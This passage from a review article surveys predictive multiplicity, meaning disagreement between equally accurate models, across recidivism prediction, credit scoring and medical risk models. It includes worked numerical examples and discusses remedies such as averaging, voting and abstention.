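Compared with a single points-based model, the rule wrongly flags about 200 fewer people but misses about 80 more recidivists. This trade-off is worthwhile if missing a recidivist is less than roughly two and a half times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. The rule still misses far fewer recidivists than RisCanvi, but it wrongly flags about five times as many people.

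The rule was 6.6 points more accurate than the single models, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.6 points higher, about as much as the single models varied between runs. So the rule was hardly better at telling recidivists from other people. It mainly produced fewer false alarms but missed more recidivists, which raises accuracy when most people are not recidivists. Predicting that nobody would return to prison would also have been about 71% accurate.

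About 55% of the people in the training data were recidivists, compared with 29% in the test year. The training data included 8,177 people released from 2010 to 2014, 44% of whom were recidivists. For people released from 2015 to 2018, less than five years had passed when the test year began, so the researchers could add only the 1,958 already known to have reoffended. On the training data, the lowest-risk rule was less accurate than the single models, at 72.3% against 76.0%.

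A rough calculation suggests how much of the gain comes from this mismatch. If the error rates had stayed as they were in training and only the share of recidivists had dropped to 29%, the rule would have gained about 3.6 points of accuracy. That is more than half of the 6.6. The rest comes from changes in the error rates themselves. Single models wrongly flagged 26.1% of non-recidivists in training but 43.0% in 2019, so the rule had more false alarms to remove. (The single models also had not gone through the search for equal error rates, so the comparison is not purely a test of the rule.)

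An institution might make much the same correction with one model by raising its cutoff, but Singh and Castillo do not report that comparison. They compared the rule with combining the models and with picking one at random for each person, and the rule had the highest balanced accuracy. They also tried training without the extra recidivists from 2015 to 2018, but this made the models less accurate. They note that the mismatch is not unique to their dataset, since nobody can confirm that a person is a non-recidivist until five years have passed.

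Some correction will therefore usually be necessary, but the lowest-risk rule makes its size depend on how many models the institution finds. Because the rule uses the lowest prediction from any model, adding a model can lower a prisoner's risk score but never raise it. A more thorough search would clear more people and miss more recidivists, even if the institution had learned nothing new about any of them.

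### Why the three studies differ

Much of the apparent contradiction between the studies disappears when their results are lined up by measure.

| | Marx and colleagues | Watson-Daniels and colleagues | Singh and Castillo |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | US defendants (COMPAS) | US defendants (COMPAS) | Catalan prisoners |
| Outcome | any rearrest | any rearrest | return to prison for a new crime |
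| Models | all linear classifiers within 1 point of error | logistic regressions within 0.01 of log-loss | 78 points-based models with extra constraints |
| What counts as a conflict | opposite verdicts | scores at least 20 points apart | opposite verdicts |
| People with any conflict | 44% | 51.4% | about 30% |
| Most predictions one rival changes | 17% | 5.4% | not reported |
| Average agreement between two models | not reported | not reported | 91% |

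The 44% is an ambiguity, which a single model that disagrees can raise, while the 91% is an average over pairs of models. The Catalan figure comparable to the 44% is the 30% of people on whom the models were not unanimous, which is well within the range of 4% to 53% that Marx and colleagues found across their eight datasets. The discrepancy of 17% means that every linear classifier within the tolerance agreed with the COMPAS baseline on at least 83% of people. This worst case is not far below the 91% average.

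The 44% figure is for reversed verdicts and the 51.4% figure is for large changes in score, so the two could be close even if they covered largely different people.

Some of the remaining gap between 44% and 30% is probably real. Marx and colleagues required only that models be accurate. Singh and Castillo also excluded models that treated a worse record as a sign of lower risk or had very unequal error rates across groups, and they suggest that this reduced disagreement. A prison service that would never deploy such models has good reason to leave them out of the count. RisCanvi's features also come from staff evaluations and cover far more of a person's life than age, charge and prior offenses do, so models that use them may disagree less. But part of the gap may exist only because the 78 models are a small sample of those that would qualify. An exact search for each person in the Catalan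 data could show how large that part is.

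## Evidence from lending

Researchers have measured disagreement between credit models mostly on public datasets, some small and decades old, rather than on loan applications from lenders' records. Their results show that equally accurate models can reach different decisions about the same applicant, but not how often a real lender's choice of model determines who gets a loan.

### Nine public datasets

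The broadest evidence comes from Cavus, who used nine datasets of 1,000 to 251,503 records. For each dataset, an automated tool trained up to 20 models, including boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and linear models. Cavus kept every model whose AUC was at least 95% of the best model's. This tolerance is loose where prediction is difficult. In one loan dataset, the best AUC was only 0.62, so Cavus could keep a model with less than three quarters of the best model's advantage over random guessing.

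Before recalibration, an average of 6.2% of the other models gave a different yes-or-no prediction from the best model for a person with the more common outcome. For people with the rarer outcome, usually default, the average was 13.8%. (Cavus calls this group the minority, referring to outcome, not ethnicity.) Because these are average shares of models, the share of people in each group with at least one conflicting prediction must be at least as high.

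The cutoff of 0.50 probably explains part of the difference. In one dataset of Polish companies, fewer than 5% failed, so most scores should lie far below 0.50. Models can easily conflict on the few companies with scores close to the cutoff, and a disproportionate share of those will be companies that failed.

One of the nine datasets records whether customers accepted a bank's marketing offer, which is not a credit outcome. The closest to mortgages is a set of 5,960 home equity loans. Much larger sets of mortgage records are public, and Cooper and colleagues released software that makes the US ones easier to use for this kind of research.

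### Language models fine-tuned on credit tables

Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, studied a newer kind of credit model. They took T0, a language model already trained on text, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a small number of labeled examples. Each example was a table row turned into sentences of the form "The [column name] is [value]". One of their datasets was German credit, which has 1,000 records.

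For each number of training examples, they fine-tuned 40 copies with different random seeds and allowed a tolerance of two percentage points of accuracy.

| Training examples | Average accuracy | Applicants with any conflict | Most verdicts one rival changes | Average disagreement between two models | Average spread of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 71% | 18% | 10% | 6% | 0.20 |
| 128 | 71% | 17% | 11% | 6% | 0.16 |
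| 512 | 72% | 23% | 12% | 7% | 0.23 |

Two models drawn at random agreed on 93% or 94% of applicants, slightly more than the 91% in Catalonia. But for about one applicant in five, at least one of the 40 models, each trained with a different random seed, would have reversed the decision. Training on more examples did not reduce the disagreement.

About 70% of the people in the German data were good customers, so a rule that approved everyone would be about 70% accurate. If the test sample had the same mix, that rule would fall within the two-point tolerance and would reverse every denial. The 17% to 23% therefore measures how much the random seed matters, not how many verdicts an equally accurate model could reverse.

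Hamman and colleagues also fine-tuned language models on artificial data with two features and plotted the verdicts. Small patches of the opposite verdict appeared even in regions where the models should have been confident, and the patches moved when the random seed changed. If credit models behave this way, a bank that sends only applications with borderline scores to an employee would miss some of the unstable verdicts.

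The researchers propose a check that takes less computation because it needs only one fine-tuned model. It averages the model's scores for the predicted class at points close to the applicant in the model's internal representation and, like the consistency score for groups of models, subtracts how much those scores vary. On an income dataset, this measure predicted conflicts between the 40 models better than the ordinary score did, with a rank correlation of 0.80 against 0.67. On the German credit data, it did not (0.54 against 0.57, with 128 training examples).

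### Recovery after default

Hibbeln, Kopp and Urban (2026) forecast recovery rates, the share of a debt that the lender gets back, for companies that had already defaulted. They used the world's largest loss database of corporate defaults, according to a notice from a finance chair at the University of Duisburg-Essen (Lehrstuhl Finance, *Neue A-Publikation im Journal of Financial Stability*, 2026). Machine learning models that were equally accurate overall gave different forecasts for individual cases, and combining different kinds of model improved forecasts on new data.

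A recovery rate is a proportion, not a yes-or-no verdict, so this study can't show what share of applicants would get conflicting verdicts. The forecasts can still affect verdicts, because they change the estimated cost of a default and therefore the cutoff for the probability of default. Suppose a lender earns $5 on a $100 loan if the borrower repays. One model forecasts that the lender would recover $40 after a default, losing $60, and another forecasts $70, a loss of $30. By Elkan's formula, the cutoff is 5/65, or 7.7%, with the first forecast and 5/35, or 14.3%, with the second. A company with a 10% probability of default gets the loan only with the second forecast, even if every model agrees on that probability.

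### Outcomes that lenders choose or never see

Lenders also have to decide what to predict. In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) point out that a lender must choose how many months of missed payments count as default. In healthcare data, they found that the choice of outcome could create considerably more disagreement than the choice among nearly optimal models for a single outcome. A credit study that uses only one definition of default misses this source of disagreement.

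Lenders observe repayment only for people they approved, so better access to their records would not solve every problem. Two models can be equally accurate on past borrowers but disagree widely about the kind of people lenders used to reject. No repayment record would then show which model is right, and the disagreement would affect the applicants with the most to gain from a different decision.

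### Reasons for refusal

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses an applicant must give her the specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. Equally accurate models can produce different reasons for the same decision.

Suppose two models each add up points for three facts about an applicant, Nora, and require 50 points for approval. The table compares her points with the average for approved applicants.

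| | Model 1: Nora | Model 1: average | Model 2: Nora | Model 2: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt relative to income | 5 | 20 | 16 | 18 |
| Time with employer | 15 | 17 | 4 | 20 |
| Payment record | 22 | 25 | 21 | 24 |
| Total | 42 | 62 | 41 | 62 |

Both models reject her application. If the lender gives the item on which she falls furthest below average as its main reason, that reason is her debts under Model 1 and her short time with her employer under Model 2.

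Either reason would be accurate for a lender that used the corresponding model, since the law requires a lender to explain its own refusal. But suppose Nora is told that her debts were the reason, and she pays them down to the average level. Her total rises to 57 under Model 1, which is enough for approval, but only to 43 under Model 2. A lender that had switched from Model 1 to Model 2 in the meantime would refuse her again, although she had fixed what it told her to fix.

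A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would reverse a verdict. *Recourse under Model Multiplicity via Argumentative Ensembling* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding counterfactual explanations that hold across equally accurate models, with little loss of accuracy. These explanations can require larger changes from the applicant. Nora, for example, would need to bring both her debts and her time with her employer to average levels to be sure of approval by a comfortable margin under both models, each of which would then give her 59 points.

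A lender that knows about both models could also pick the one whose reasons look better. Cavus connects multiplicity to earlier research on "fairwashing", the practice of selecting models or explanations that falsely appear nondiscriminatory. Nora could not detect this from a single letter.

### Looking for a less discriminatory model

A lender can also use the choice between models to treat groups more equally. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and two models are each wrong about 40 of the 200. Model A approves 70 men and 50 women, while Model B approves 64 men and 58 women. Choosing B reduces the gap in approval rates from 20 percentage points to 6 with no loss of accuracy.

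This possibility matters under the US doctrine of disparate impact, which concerns practices that produce unequal results for protected groups. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* describes how a case proceeds in three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a system distributes loans, jobs or housing at different rates to different groups.
2. The company argues that the system is a business necessity, typically because it is the most accurate one available.
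3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

The third step already gives lenders a reason to look for alternatives before somebody else finds one. Emily Black and other scholars go further and argue for a duty to search. If many models are equally accurate, a lender can't use accuracy to justify a disparity until it has checked whether another of those models has a smaller one. The lender is also in the best position to check, since it has the data and trains the models. Jain, Wang and colleagues note in *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) that courts have sometimes required defendants to conduct a "reasonable search".

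*Be Intentional About Fairness!* found that a model drawn at random from the Rashomon set was much less fair than the fairest one in it. A lender that considers only accuracy is therefore unlikely to find the fairest model by chance, which supports searching for it deliberately.

The paper also proves that, with enough data and a small enough tolerance, the average model in the set is as inaccurate as the tolerance allows. It counts every possible list of verdicts as a model, and far more lists have close to the maximum allowed error than close to the minimum. Suppose there are 100 applicants, each change to the best list adds one error, and the tolerance is five extra errors. About 75 million lists change exactly five verdicts, but only about 4 million change fewer. A lender that raises the tolerance to find fairer models should therefore expect most of the additional models to be nearly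 as inaccurate as the new tolerance allows. Ordinary credit models can produce only a small fraction of these lists, so the proportions may differ in practice.

Finding the fairest model is computationally hard in general, although *Be Intentional About Fairness!* gives fast methods for some cases. To enforce a lender's duty to search, a court would have to decide when a search had been thorough enough, and how much less accurate a fairer model could be and still count as equally good.

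The improvement may also disappear once the model is in use. Jain and colleagues cite research in which models that were less discriminatory in the original data became more discriminatory on new people. This risk is predictable when a lender picks the model with the smallest gap from among hundreds, because some gaps will be small by chance. The lender should test its chosen model on applicants whose data was not used in the search.

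Smaller gaps between groups do not settle conflicts between individuals either. If a lender switches to Model B because it has smaller gaps, a man who loses his loan as a result can still point to an equally accurate model that would have approved him. But the lender has a reason for its choice, which it would not have if it had picked a model arbitrarily.

Finally, the legal pressure depends on enforcement. Executive Order 14281 directs federal agencies to give disparate impact a lower priority. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* argued in November 2025 that the order left the written law and the threat of liability in place. The argument for a duty to search would be much weaker in lending if courts or regulators decided that credit law does not cover disparate impact.

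### Verdicts under a fixed budget

Some lenders have money for only a fixed number of loans, k. They rank applicants by score and approve the top k, so the cutoff is the lowest score among those approved. Whether a person gets a loan then depends on everyone else's score as well as her own.

Suppose a lender can make two loans, and two models estimate each applicant's probability of repaying:

| Applicant | Model 1 | Model 2 | Approved by |
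|---|---|---|---|
| Pia | 0.90 | 0.90 | both |
| Quinn | 0.80 | 0.80 | Model 1 |
| Ravi | 0.75 | 0.85 | Model 2 |
| Sol | 0.60 | 0.60 | neither |

Quinn's score is the same under both models, but Quinn loses the loan under Model 2 because Ravi's score has risen. Quinn's viable prediction range has a width of zero, so the conflict doesn't show up in it. With a fixed cutoff of 0.70, both models would have approved Pia, Quinn and Ravi. Conversely, if a third model lowered everyone's score by 0.25, all four would be turned down under the fixed cutoff, but their ranking would stay the same, so awarding two loans by rank would still favor the same two applicants.

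In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels and colleagues adapt ambiguity to this setting. Ordinary ambiguity can be high just because some models approve far more people than others, but a lender with a fixed budget can't approve that many more. They therefore compare models that select the same number of people. Their first measure is the share of all applicants whose outcome would change under at least one model in the Rashomon set. The second is the share of applicants selected by the baseline model whom at least one model in the set would drop.

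Ambiguity among all applicants can differ greatly from ambiguity among those selected. Suppose the baseline model selects 100 of 1,000 applicants. Of those 100, 60 would be rejected by at least one other equally accurate model, and of the remaining 900, 140 would be selected by at least one. Ambiguity is then 20% among all applicants but 60% among those selected. For a lender with few loans to give, the 20% figure can look reassuring even when most of the approved applicants could have been rejected under another equally accurate model.

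### Equally good ways to share out the loans

Jain and colleagues start with the selections rather than the models. They call a set of selected people an allocation and measure its utility by the share who are qualified, which in lending could mean those who would repay. Allocation multiplicity occurs when several allocations have nearly the same utility.

If n people apply, n′ of them are qualified, and the lender selects k people of whom k′ are qualified, the number of allocations with exactly the same utility is

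C(n′, k′) × C(n − n′, k − k′),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. Suppose 6 of 10 applicants would repay, and the lender makes five loans, four of them to people who repay. There are 15 ways to choose the four and 4 ways to choose the fifth person, so 60 allocations do equally well. With 100 applicants, 50 of them qualified, and 25 loans of which 21 go to qualified people, the number is about 2 × 10¹⁹.

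Jain and colleagues tested how many of these possibilities a Rashomon set covers. They used partly synthetic data from a hospital program for high-risk patients, not from a lender. They counted patients as qualified if they would have at least a certain number of chronic illnesses in the following year. In each of 250 simulations, 1,000 patients competed for a limited number of places. The researchers generated models in four ways: using different features, resampling the training data, shuffling its order, or perturbing a network's weights. For each method, they kept the models whose validation loss was within 0.01 of the best one.

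Many models selected the same patients. When 32% of patients were qualified and the program had places for 25%, shuffling produced 959 models but only 75 different allocations. Resampling produced 997 models and 997 different allocations. Even so, the results fell short of three benefits that researchers had hoped to get from having many good models.

The first was less discrimination, which the researchers measured by dividing the average number of chronic illnesses among selected Black patients by the average among selected white patients. A ratio above 1 means Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. The lowest ratios the four methods found were between 1.12 and 1.19, but an allocation with the same utility could have achieved 0.86.

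Two allocations drawn from the models gave a patient the same outcome 95% to 99% of the time, compared with 80% for two drawn from all the equally good allocations. Depending on the method, between 15% and 30% of qualified patients never got a place under any model. These results weaken another hope researchers had, that if institutions used different models, a person turned down by one could succeed at another. If credit models behave similarly, every local bank could reject some applicants who would repay, even if no two banks used the same model.

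Averaging the models favored older patients more than a typical equally good allocation did, contrary to the third hope, that averaging would give a fairer result. Averaging also can't represent people whom all the models rank low.

Jain and colleagues give several reasons for these shortfalls. Models perform differently in use than in training, institutions always pick the people with the top scores rather than using, say, a weighted lottery, and the available data can make some qualified people look risky to every model.

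Their benchmark is demanding, however, because it relies on hindsight. In the example with 100 applicants, only about one in 16,000 of the possible ways to choose 25 people includes exactly 21 who are qualified. A lender can't identify those selections before the loans come due, and choosing at random would give only about half the loans to people who repay. The researchers also calculated the ratio of 0.86 from an allocation they built using patients' actual illnesses in the following year. The study therefore shows how much fairer allocations could be with better information, but a lender with only its existing data could not choose such an allocation. Jain and colleagues accept that institutions often lack this information and urge them to collect more. New information about an applicant whom every model ranks low may help her more than training another model on the same data.

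## Evidence from medicine

Medical research on disagreement between models covers image classifiers, which name a diagnosis from a scan or photograph, and risk scores, which estimate a patient's probability of illness or death. Doctors often use risk scores with a fixed treatment cutoff.

### Fifteen hundred image classifiers

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 neural networks on abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. For their main experiments, they trained 50 networks on each dataset with each of four architectures, or network designs. They used the other 500 networks to test the effect of size. Every network started from weights trained on a large collection of ordinary images. The researchers set the last layer, which produces the diagnosis, to random values and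 then trained the whole network. The networks in each group of 50 differed only in these random starting values.

Accuracy still varied by up to 16 percentage points within a group. A network counted as equally good if the 95% confidence interval for its error rate overlapped with that of the best network in its group. Only two of the 1,000 networks in the main experiments failed this test. However, the test is lenient when there are few images. Of the 156 breast ultrasounds in the test set, the best network with the EfficientNetB2 architecture misclassified 11, and a network that misclassified 27 would still have counted as equally good.

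The coin-toss test is stricter and uses only the cases where two models give opposite answers. For abdominal CT scans and the ConvNeXt architecture, it could not distinguish 12% of the other networks from the best one on the test images. Some of the lead held by the best of the 50 networks was probably due to luck, and the figure was 67% when the researchers instead compared the networks with the first one they had trained. In every group, this test also could not distinguish at least some networks from the best.

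Lockfisch and colleagues call a case unstable if the 50 networks are not unanimous about it. The share of unstable cases, a measure of ambiguity, ranged from 1.2% for blood cells with ConvNeXt to 50% for breast ultrasounds with EfficientNetB2. Two of those EfficientNetB2 networks drawn at random still agreed on 89% of the ultrasounds.

These figures probably understate the problem, because all 50 networks shared the same pretrained weights, training images and settings. Frohnapfel and colleagues found that keeping the training data fixed can make estimates of conflict far too low. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, used simulated patients to compare the effects of changing the random seed and changing the training data. They trained a neural network 100 times on 500 patients and looked at people whose true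 risk was between 0.4 and 0.5. The middle 95% of a person's scores spanned 0.14 on average when only the seed changed, and 0.49 when each network learned from a new sample. Changing only the seed therefore produced just over a quarter of the spread seen with new samples, although the paper's abstract calls the two effects comparable.

### When disagreement equals error

The generalization disagreement equality, which Lockfisch and colleagues take from earlier work, links disagreement to accuracy more tightly than the upper limits described earlier. Under this equality, two independently trained models disagree about as often as a single model is wrong. Counting disagreements doesn't require knowing the true diagnoses, so if the equality held, a hospital could estimate a model's error rate from unlabeled scans.

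The equality requires the models' votes to be well calibrated. Suppose a share q of the models predict disease for a patient. Two models drawn at random disagree about that patient with probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

For each patient, q is the share of models that predict disease. These votes are calibrated if, among all patients with the same q, a share q have the disease. A randomly drawn model misses a sick patient in this group with probability 1 − q and wrongly flags a healthy one with probability q. If the votes are calibrated, the model's error rate in the group is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is also the probability that two randomly drawn models disagree about a patient in the group.

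For example, suppose 80% of the models predict disease for each of 100 patients, and 80 of the patients have it. On average, a model misses 16 of the 80 sick patients and wrongly flags 16 of the 20 healthy ones, making 32 errors. Two models picked at random also disagree about 32 patients on average. If only 60 of the patients are sick, the average model misses 12 sick patients and wrongly flags 32 healthy ones, making 44 errors, but the disagreement stays at 32. If all the models predict disease for all 100 patients, they never disagree, however many of the patients are healthy.

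Lockfisch and colleagues state that networks like theirs are naturally well calibrated, but their results suggest otherwise for some of the datasets. The table compares error and disagreement for the EfficientNetB2 networks.

| Images | Average error of one network | Disagreement between two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Abdominal CT scans | 6.4% | 4.1% |
| Breast ultrasounds | 11.5% | 10.6% |
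| Retinal scans | 11.9% | 4.7% |
| Chest X-rays | at least 16.4% | 2.7% |

The error and disagreement rates are close for breast ultrasounds, but on chest X-rays even the best network was wrong about six times as often as two networks disagreed. A hospital that used disagreement to estimate error on chest X-rays would greatly overestimate the networks' accuracy. The networks' shared starting weights and training data may partly explain the gap, since they make the networks more likely to make the same mistakes.

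Shared labels can have the same effect. Some labels in the X-ray training data were marked as uncertain. The researchers converted these to "present" for three of the five conditions they tested and to "absent" for the other two. If that rule was wrong for some type of image, all 50 networks would have learned the same mistake, and training more networks on the same labels would not have revealed it.

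### Larger networks and greater accuracy

Black and colleagues warned that developers who gain accuracy by using more complex models may also get more disagreement between models. To test this, Lockfisch and colleagues trained 50 networks with 5.3 million parameters and 50 of a larger version with 19.5 million on each of five datasets. On retinal scans, the larger networks raised average accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1% and the share of cases on which all 50 agreed by 9.9 percentage points. On breast ultrasounds, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1% and unanimity by 12.8 points. On the other three datasets, accuracy changed by at most 0.7 points and unanimity by at most 0.6.

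So disagreement fell where accuracy improved and hardly changed elsewhere. But both networks were already very large, so the experiment can't show what happens when a developer replaces a simple model with a complex one. Miller and Blume compared logistic regression with a neural network that had 33,841 parameters. When trained on 500 simulated patients, both were about 73% accurate. For people with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, the neural network's scores spanned 0.49 across training samples, compared with 0.26 for logistic regression. A more complex model can therefore add a lot of disagreement without improving accuracy, as Black and colleagues feared.

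The overall rate of agreement between models can also stay stable while the cases they agree on change. On chest X-rays, the share of unanimous cases was almost the same for both network sizes, yet 5.2% of cases switched between unanimous and contested. A hospital that upgraded its network would see little change in overall agreement, but the models would disagree about a partly different set of patients.

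### Ensembles that abstain

Lockfisch and colleagues also combined networks into ensembles of two, five or ten. An ensemble gave a diagnosis only if all its members agreed. Otherwise it abstained, which in a hospital would mean passing the case to a doctor.

Larger ensembles answered fewer cases, but a larger share of their answers were correct. They also agreed with each other more often in most of the tests. For abdominal CT scans with EfficientNetB2, a second network confirmed 95.9% of a single network's diagnoses, while a second ensemble of ten confirmed 97.6% of the diagnoses the first one gave. For breast ultrasounds, the share confirmed fell from 89.4% with single networks to 87.0% with ensembles. A diagnosis also counts as unconfirmed if the second ensemble abstains, so this drop doesn't necessarily mean the ensembles contradicted each other more.

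An ensemble that can abstain leaves fewer cases unanswered on datasets where its networks rarely disagree. All 50 EfficientNetB2 networks agreed on half of the breast ultrasounds, so any ensemble drawn from them would answer at least that half. An ensemble of ConvNeXt networks would answer at least 98.8% of the blood cell cases.

The method can't catch errors that all the networks share. On chest X-rays, the ensembles agreed with one another more than single networks did, but they still consistently misdiagnosed some cases. If a hospital sent doctors only the cases on which the ensemble abstained, they would not see the ones it consistently misdiagnosed.

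### Breast cancer and sleep apnea scores

Exact search finds much more disagreement between risk scores than retraining found between image classifiers. Using the same method and tolerance as for the COMPAS data, Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that a competing model could change the estimated risk by at least 20 percentage points for 35.3% of people in a breast cancer dataset and 95.8% in a sleep apnea dataset. But discrepancy was only 3.6% for breast cancer and 1.2% for apnea, so replacing a clinic's apnea model with another from the set would change very few scores by that much.

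Models disagree more often about patients with uncommon features. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that, across their seven datasets, fewer than 10% of people who shared their exact features with more than 20 others had contested scores. Disagreement also depends on how well the features separate sick people from healthy ones. In artificial data with a looser tolerance, ambiguity rose from 1% to 21% as the two groups overlapped more.

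Models based on hospital records raise similar concerns. Dusenberry and colleagues (2020) analyzed model uncertainty in electronic health records, in work that Watson-Daniels and colleagues cite among Bayesian approaches. Miller and Blume describe a study by Lopez-Martinez and colleagues (2022) in which retraining a model on identical data significantly changed the order in which it ranked high-risk patients. That order matters when a care program has few places.

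### A patient at the statin cutoff

At the time of a study by Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), English guidelines recommended considering a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, for people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was 10% or more. Doctors estimated this risk with a model called QRISK2. In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, the researchers used the records of about 3.9 million patients to build Model A, which had the same risk factors as QRISK2, and a series of alternatives that added more information. Harrell's C, which is like AUC but also accounts for when patients fall ill, was 0.86 or 0.87 for women under every model.

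Suppose Model A gives a patient named Vera a risk of 9.5%. Her doctor would not offer her a statin based on this score. The usual 95% confidence interval would not raise doubts, because it runs from 9.1% to 9.9% on average for women with a risk of 9–10%. The table shows the risks that the other models gave women in that band.

| Model | What it adds to the previous one | Middle 95% of risks | Women at or above 10% |
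|---|---|---|---|
| B | more medical history, such as migraine | 8.0–13.5% | 21% |
| C | alcohol abuse, anxiety, frequent use of health care | 7.7–16.1% | 23% |
| D | calendar year | 4.9–15.0% | 26% |
| E | region of England | 4.6–15.5% | 27% |
| F | estimates of missing measurements that vary between patients, instead of averages | 4.4–16.3% | 29% |

If Vera is typical of this group, she has a 29% chance of qualifying for a statin under Model F. A woman with a risk of 10.5% under Model A does qualify, but 57% of women in her risk band would fall below the cutoff under Model F. Confidence intervals don't reflect this disagreement between models because they are calculated for a fixed set of risk factors.

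Not all of this disagreement is arbitrary. If anxiety raises the risk, a model that includes it has good reason to give Vera a different score. Calendar year had the largest effect on scores, because the rate of cardiovascular disease fell by about 4% a year and Model A ignored the trend. Pate and colleagues estimated that Model A put 6.7 million people in England above the cutoff in 2016, and that 3.8 million of them would fall below it under Model F. If the trend is real, Model A overestimated the risk for many of these people, and data from recent patients could show this. The researchers wanted more work on the trend before anyone relied on it, because changes in how doctors record data or prescribe statins might explain part of it.

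*Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (Li, Sperrin and colleagues, 2020) compared 19 prediction methods on data from 3.66 million English patients. All but one used the same risk factors, taken from QRISK3, the successor to QRISK2. The models had similar discrimination, with C statistics of about 0.87. But patients with a risk of 9.5–10.5% under QRISK3 had risks of 2.9–9.2% under one random forest and 2.4–7.2% under one neural network. Of the patients whom QRISK3 placed above a cutoff of 7.5%, 57.8% would fall below it under another model.

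Many of these models were not equally good, so their disagreement is weaker evidence of predictive multiplicity than it appears. Patients often move away or die of other causes before the ten years are up. Several of the machine learning models treated these patients as if they had stayed healthy for the full ten years, and therefore underestimated everyone's risk. The ranges given earlier for the random forest and neural network lie entirely below the QRISK3 band, which suggests a consistent bias rather than disagreement between equally good models. The C statistic does not detect this kind of bias because it depends only on how a model ranks patients. Li and colleagues note that a model could get a perfect C statistic by giving everyone who falls ill a risk just above 50% and everyone else exactly 50%. Models should therefore count as equally good for use at a treatment cutoff only if they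 are also well calibrated.

Even a well-calibrated model can miss differences between places. According to Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, a University of Manchester team found that a QRISK3 score of 10% could correspond to a risk between 7.2% and 13.7%, depending on the patient's GP practice.

### Instability in clinical prediction models

Riley and Collins's method refits a model on resampled data and compares each patient's scores to estimate how they would have differed if the developers had started with different patients. Unlike a Rashomon set, the collection of refitted models can include some that perform noticeably worse than the original.

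Sample size greatly affects how much models disagree about a patient's risk. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, used data from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments in which about 7% of patients died within 30 days. They built one model from all 40,830 patients and another from only 500, then refitted each 10,000 times. The model built from 500 patients estimated one patient's risk of death at 24%, but the middle 95% of estimates from its refitted versions ranged from about 8% to 58%. These ranges were much narrower for the model built from all the patients.

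Such a wide interval does not necessarily affect the treatment. Miller and Blume used a cutoff of about 7% for the same trial. They found that neural networks' predictions varied most for high-risk patients, whose scores were mostly too far above the cutoff for the decision to change. The patient with the 8–58% interval would also stay above 7% under nearly all the refitted models.

In another example, a man will have a biopsy for prostate cancer if his risk is at least 5%. The fitted model gives him 5.1%, so he would have the biopsy. If he used the average over the refitted models, 4.7%, he would not. The median is 4.3%, so more than half of the refitted models put his risk below 5%. Riley and colleagues prefer the average because it accounts for uncertainty in the model. They also suggest seeking more information when a patient's refitted scores are split inconclusively around the cutoff,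 for example 60% below and 40% above.

They recommend reporting how uncertain a clinical prediction model's estimates are, even when doctors base decisions on a single number. They also want reviewers to flag a model with very uncertain estimates as having a high risk of bias, especially if nobody has tested it well on new patients. Refitting large neural networks takes a lot of computation, though. Riley and Collins recommend at least 200 refitted models, which Lockfisch and colleagues consider largely infeasible for modern machine learning.

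In November 2026, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, extended the recommendations to external validation, in which researchers test an existing model on new patients. Such studies normally report only the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of test patients. The new method adds the uncertainty that comes from how the model was built:

total variance = variance from the model + variance from the test sample

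To estimate the first part, the researchers draw many plausible versions of the model and measure how each performs on the test patients. M² is the model's share of the total. When they developed a model on 1,231 GUSTO-I patients and tested it on 1,717 others, M² was 12% for the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted risks. It was 78% for the calibration slope, which is ideally 1 and shows whether the predicted risks are too extreme or not extreme enough. The conventional 95% interval for the slope was 0.91 to 1.34, and including model uncertainty widened it to 0.67 to 1.58.

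Sadatsafavi and colleagues also measured how much better it would be to treat patients according to the model than to treat everyone or no one. The model accounted for 58% of the variance in this benefit at a treatment cutoff of 2%, but only 26% at 10%. They suggest that a guideline committee might accept this model for treatment decisions at the 10% cutoff, but hold off on accepting it for telling patients their exact risks.

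## Combining models, abstaining and other ways to settle a conflict

An institution that knows its equally accurate models disagree about a person still has to decide what to do. It can combine the models, withhold a prediction, choose at random, give the person the benefit of the doubt, or use past outcomes to correct the models until they agree.

Three equally accurate models gave Person D from the earlier table scores of 0.20, 0.45 and 0.80. Suppose these scores estimate her probability of default, and the lender denies a loan at 0.50 or above.

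| Remedy | What it does with D's scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average the scores | (0.20 + 0.45 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.48 | approve |
| Majority vote | two models approve, one denies | approve |
| Abstain when the vote is close | two to one is too close | no verdict |
| Pick a model at random | two of the three models approve | approve, with probability 2/3 |
| Most favorable verdict | at least one model approves | approve |
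| Reconciliation | corrects the models using past outcomes | depends on those outcomes |

D does well under most of these remedies, but an applicant with scores of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.80 would not. She would be denied the loan under both averaging and voting, and choosing one of the three models at random would give her a one-in-three chance of approval. Only using the most favorable verdict would guarantee her the loan.

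### Averaging and voting

Averaging turns several scores into one, which the lender then compares with the cutoff. It comes with a guarantee about squared error, the squared gap between a score and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for repayment):

error of the average score = average error of the models − variance of their scores

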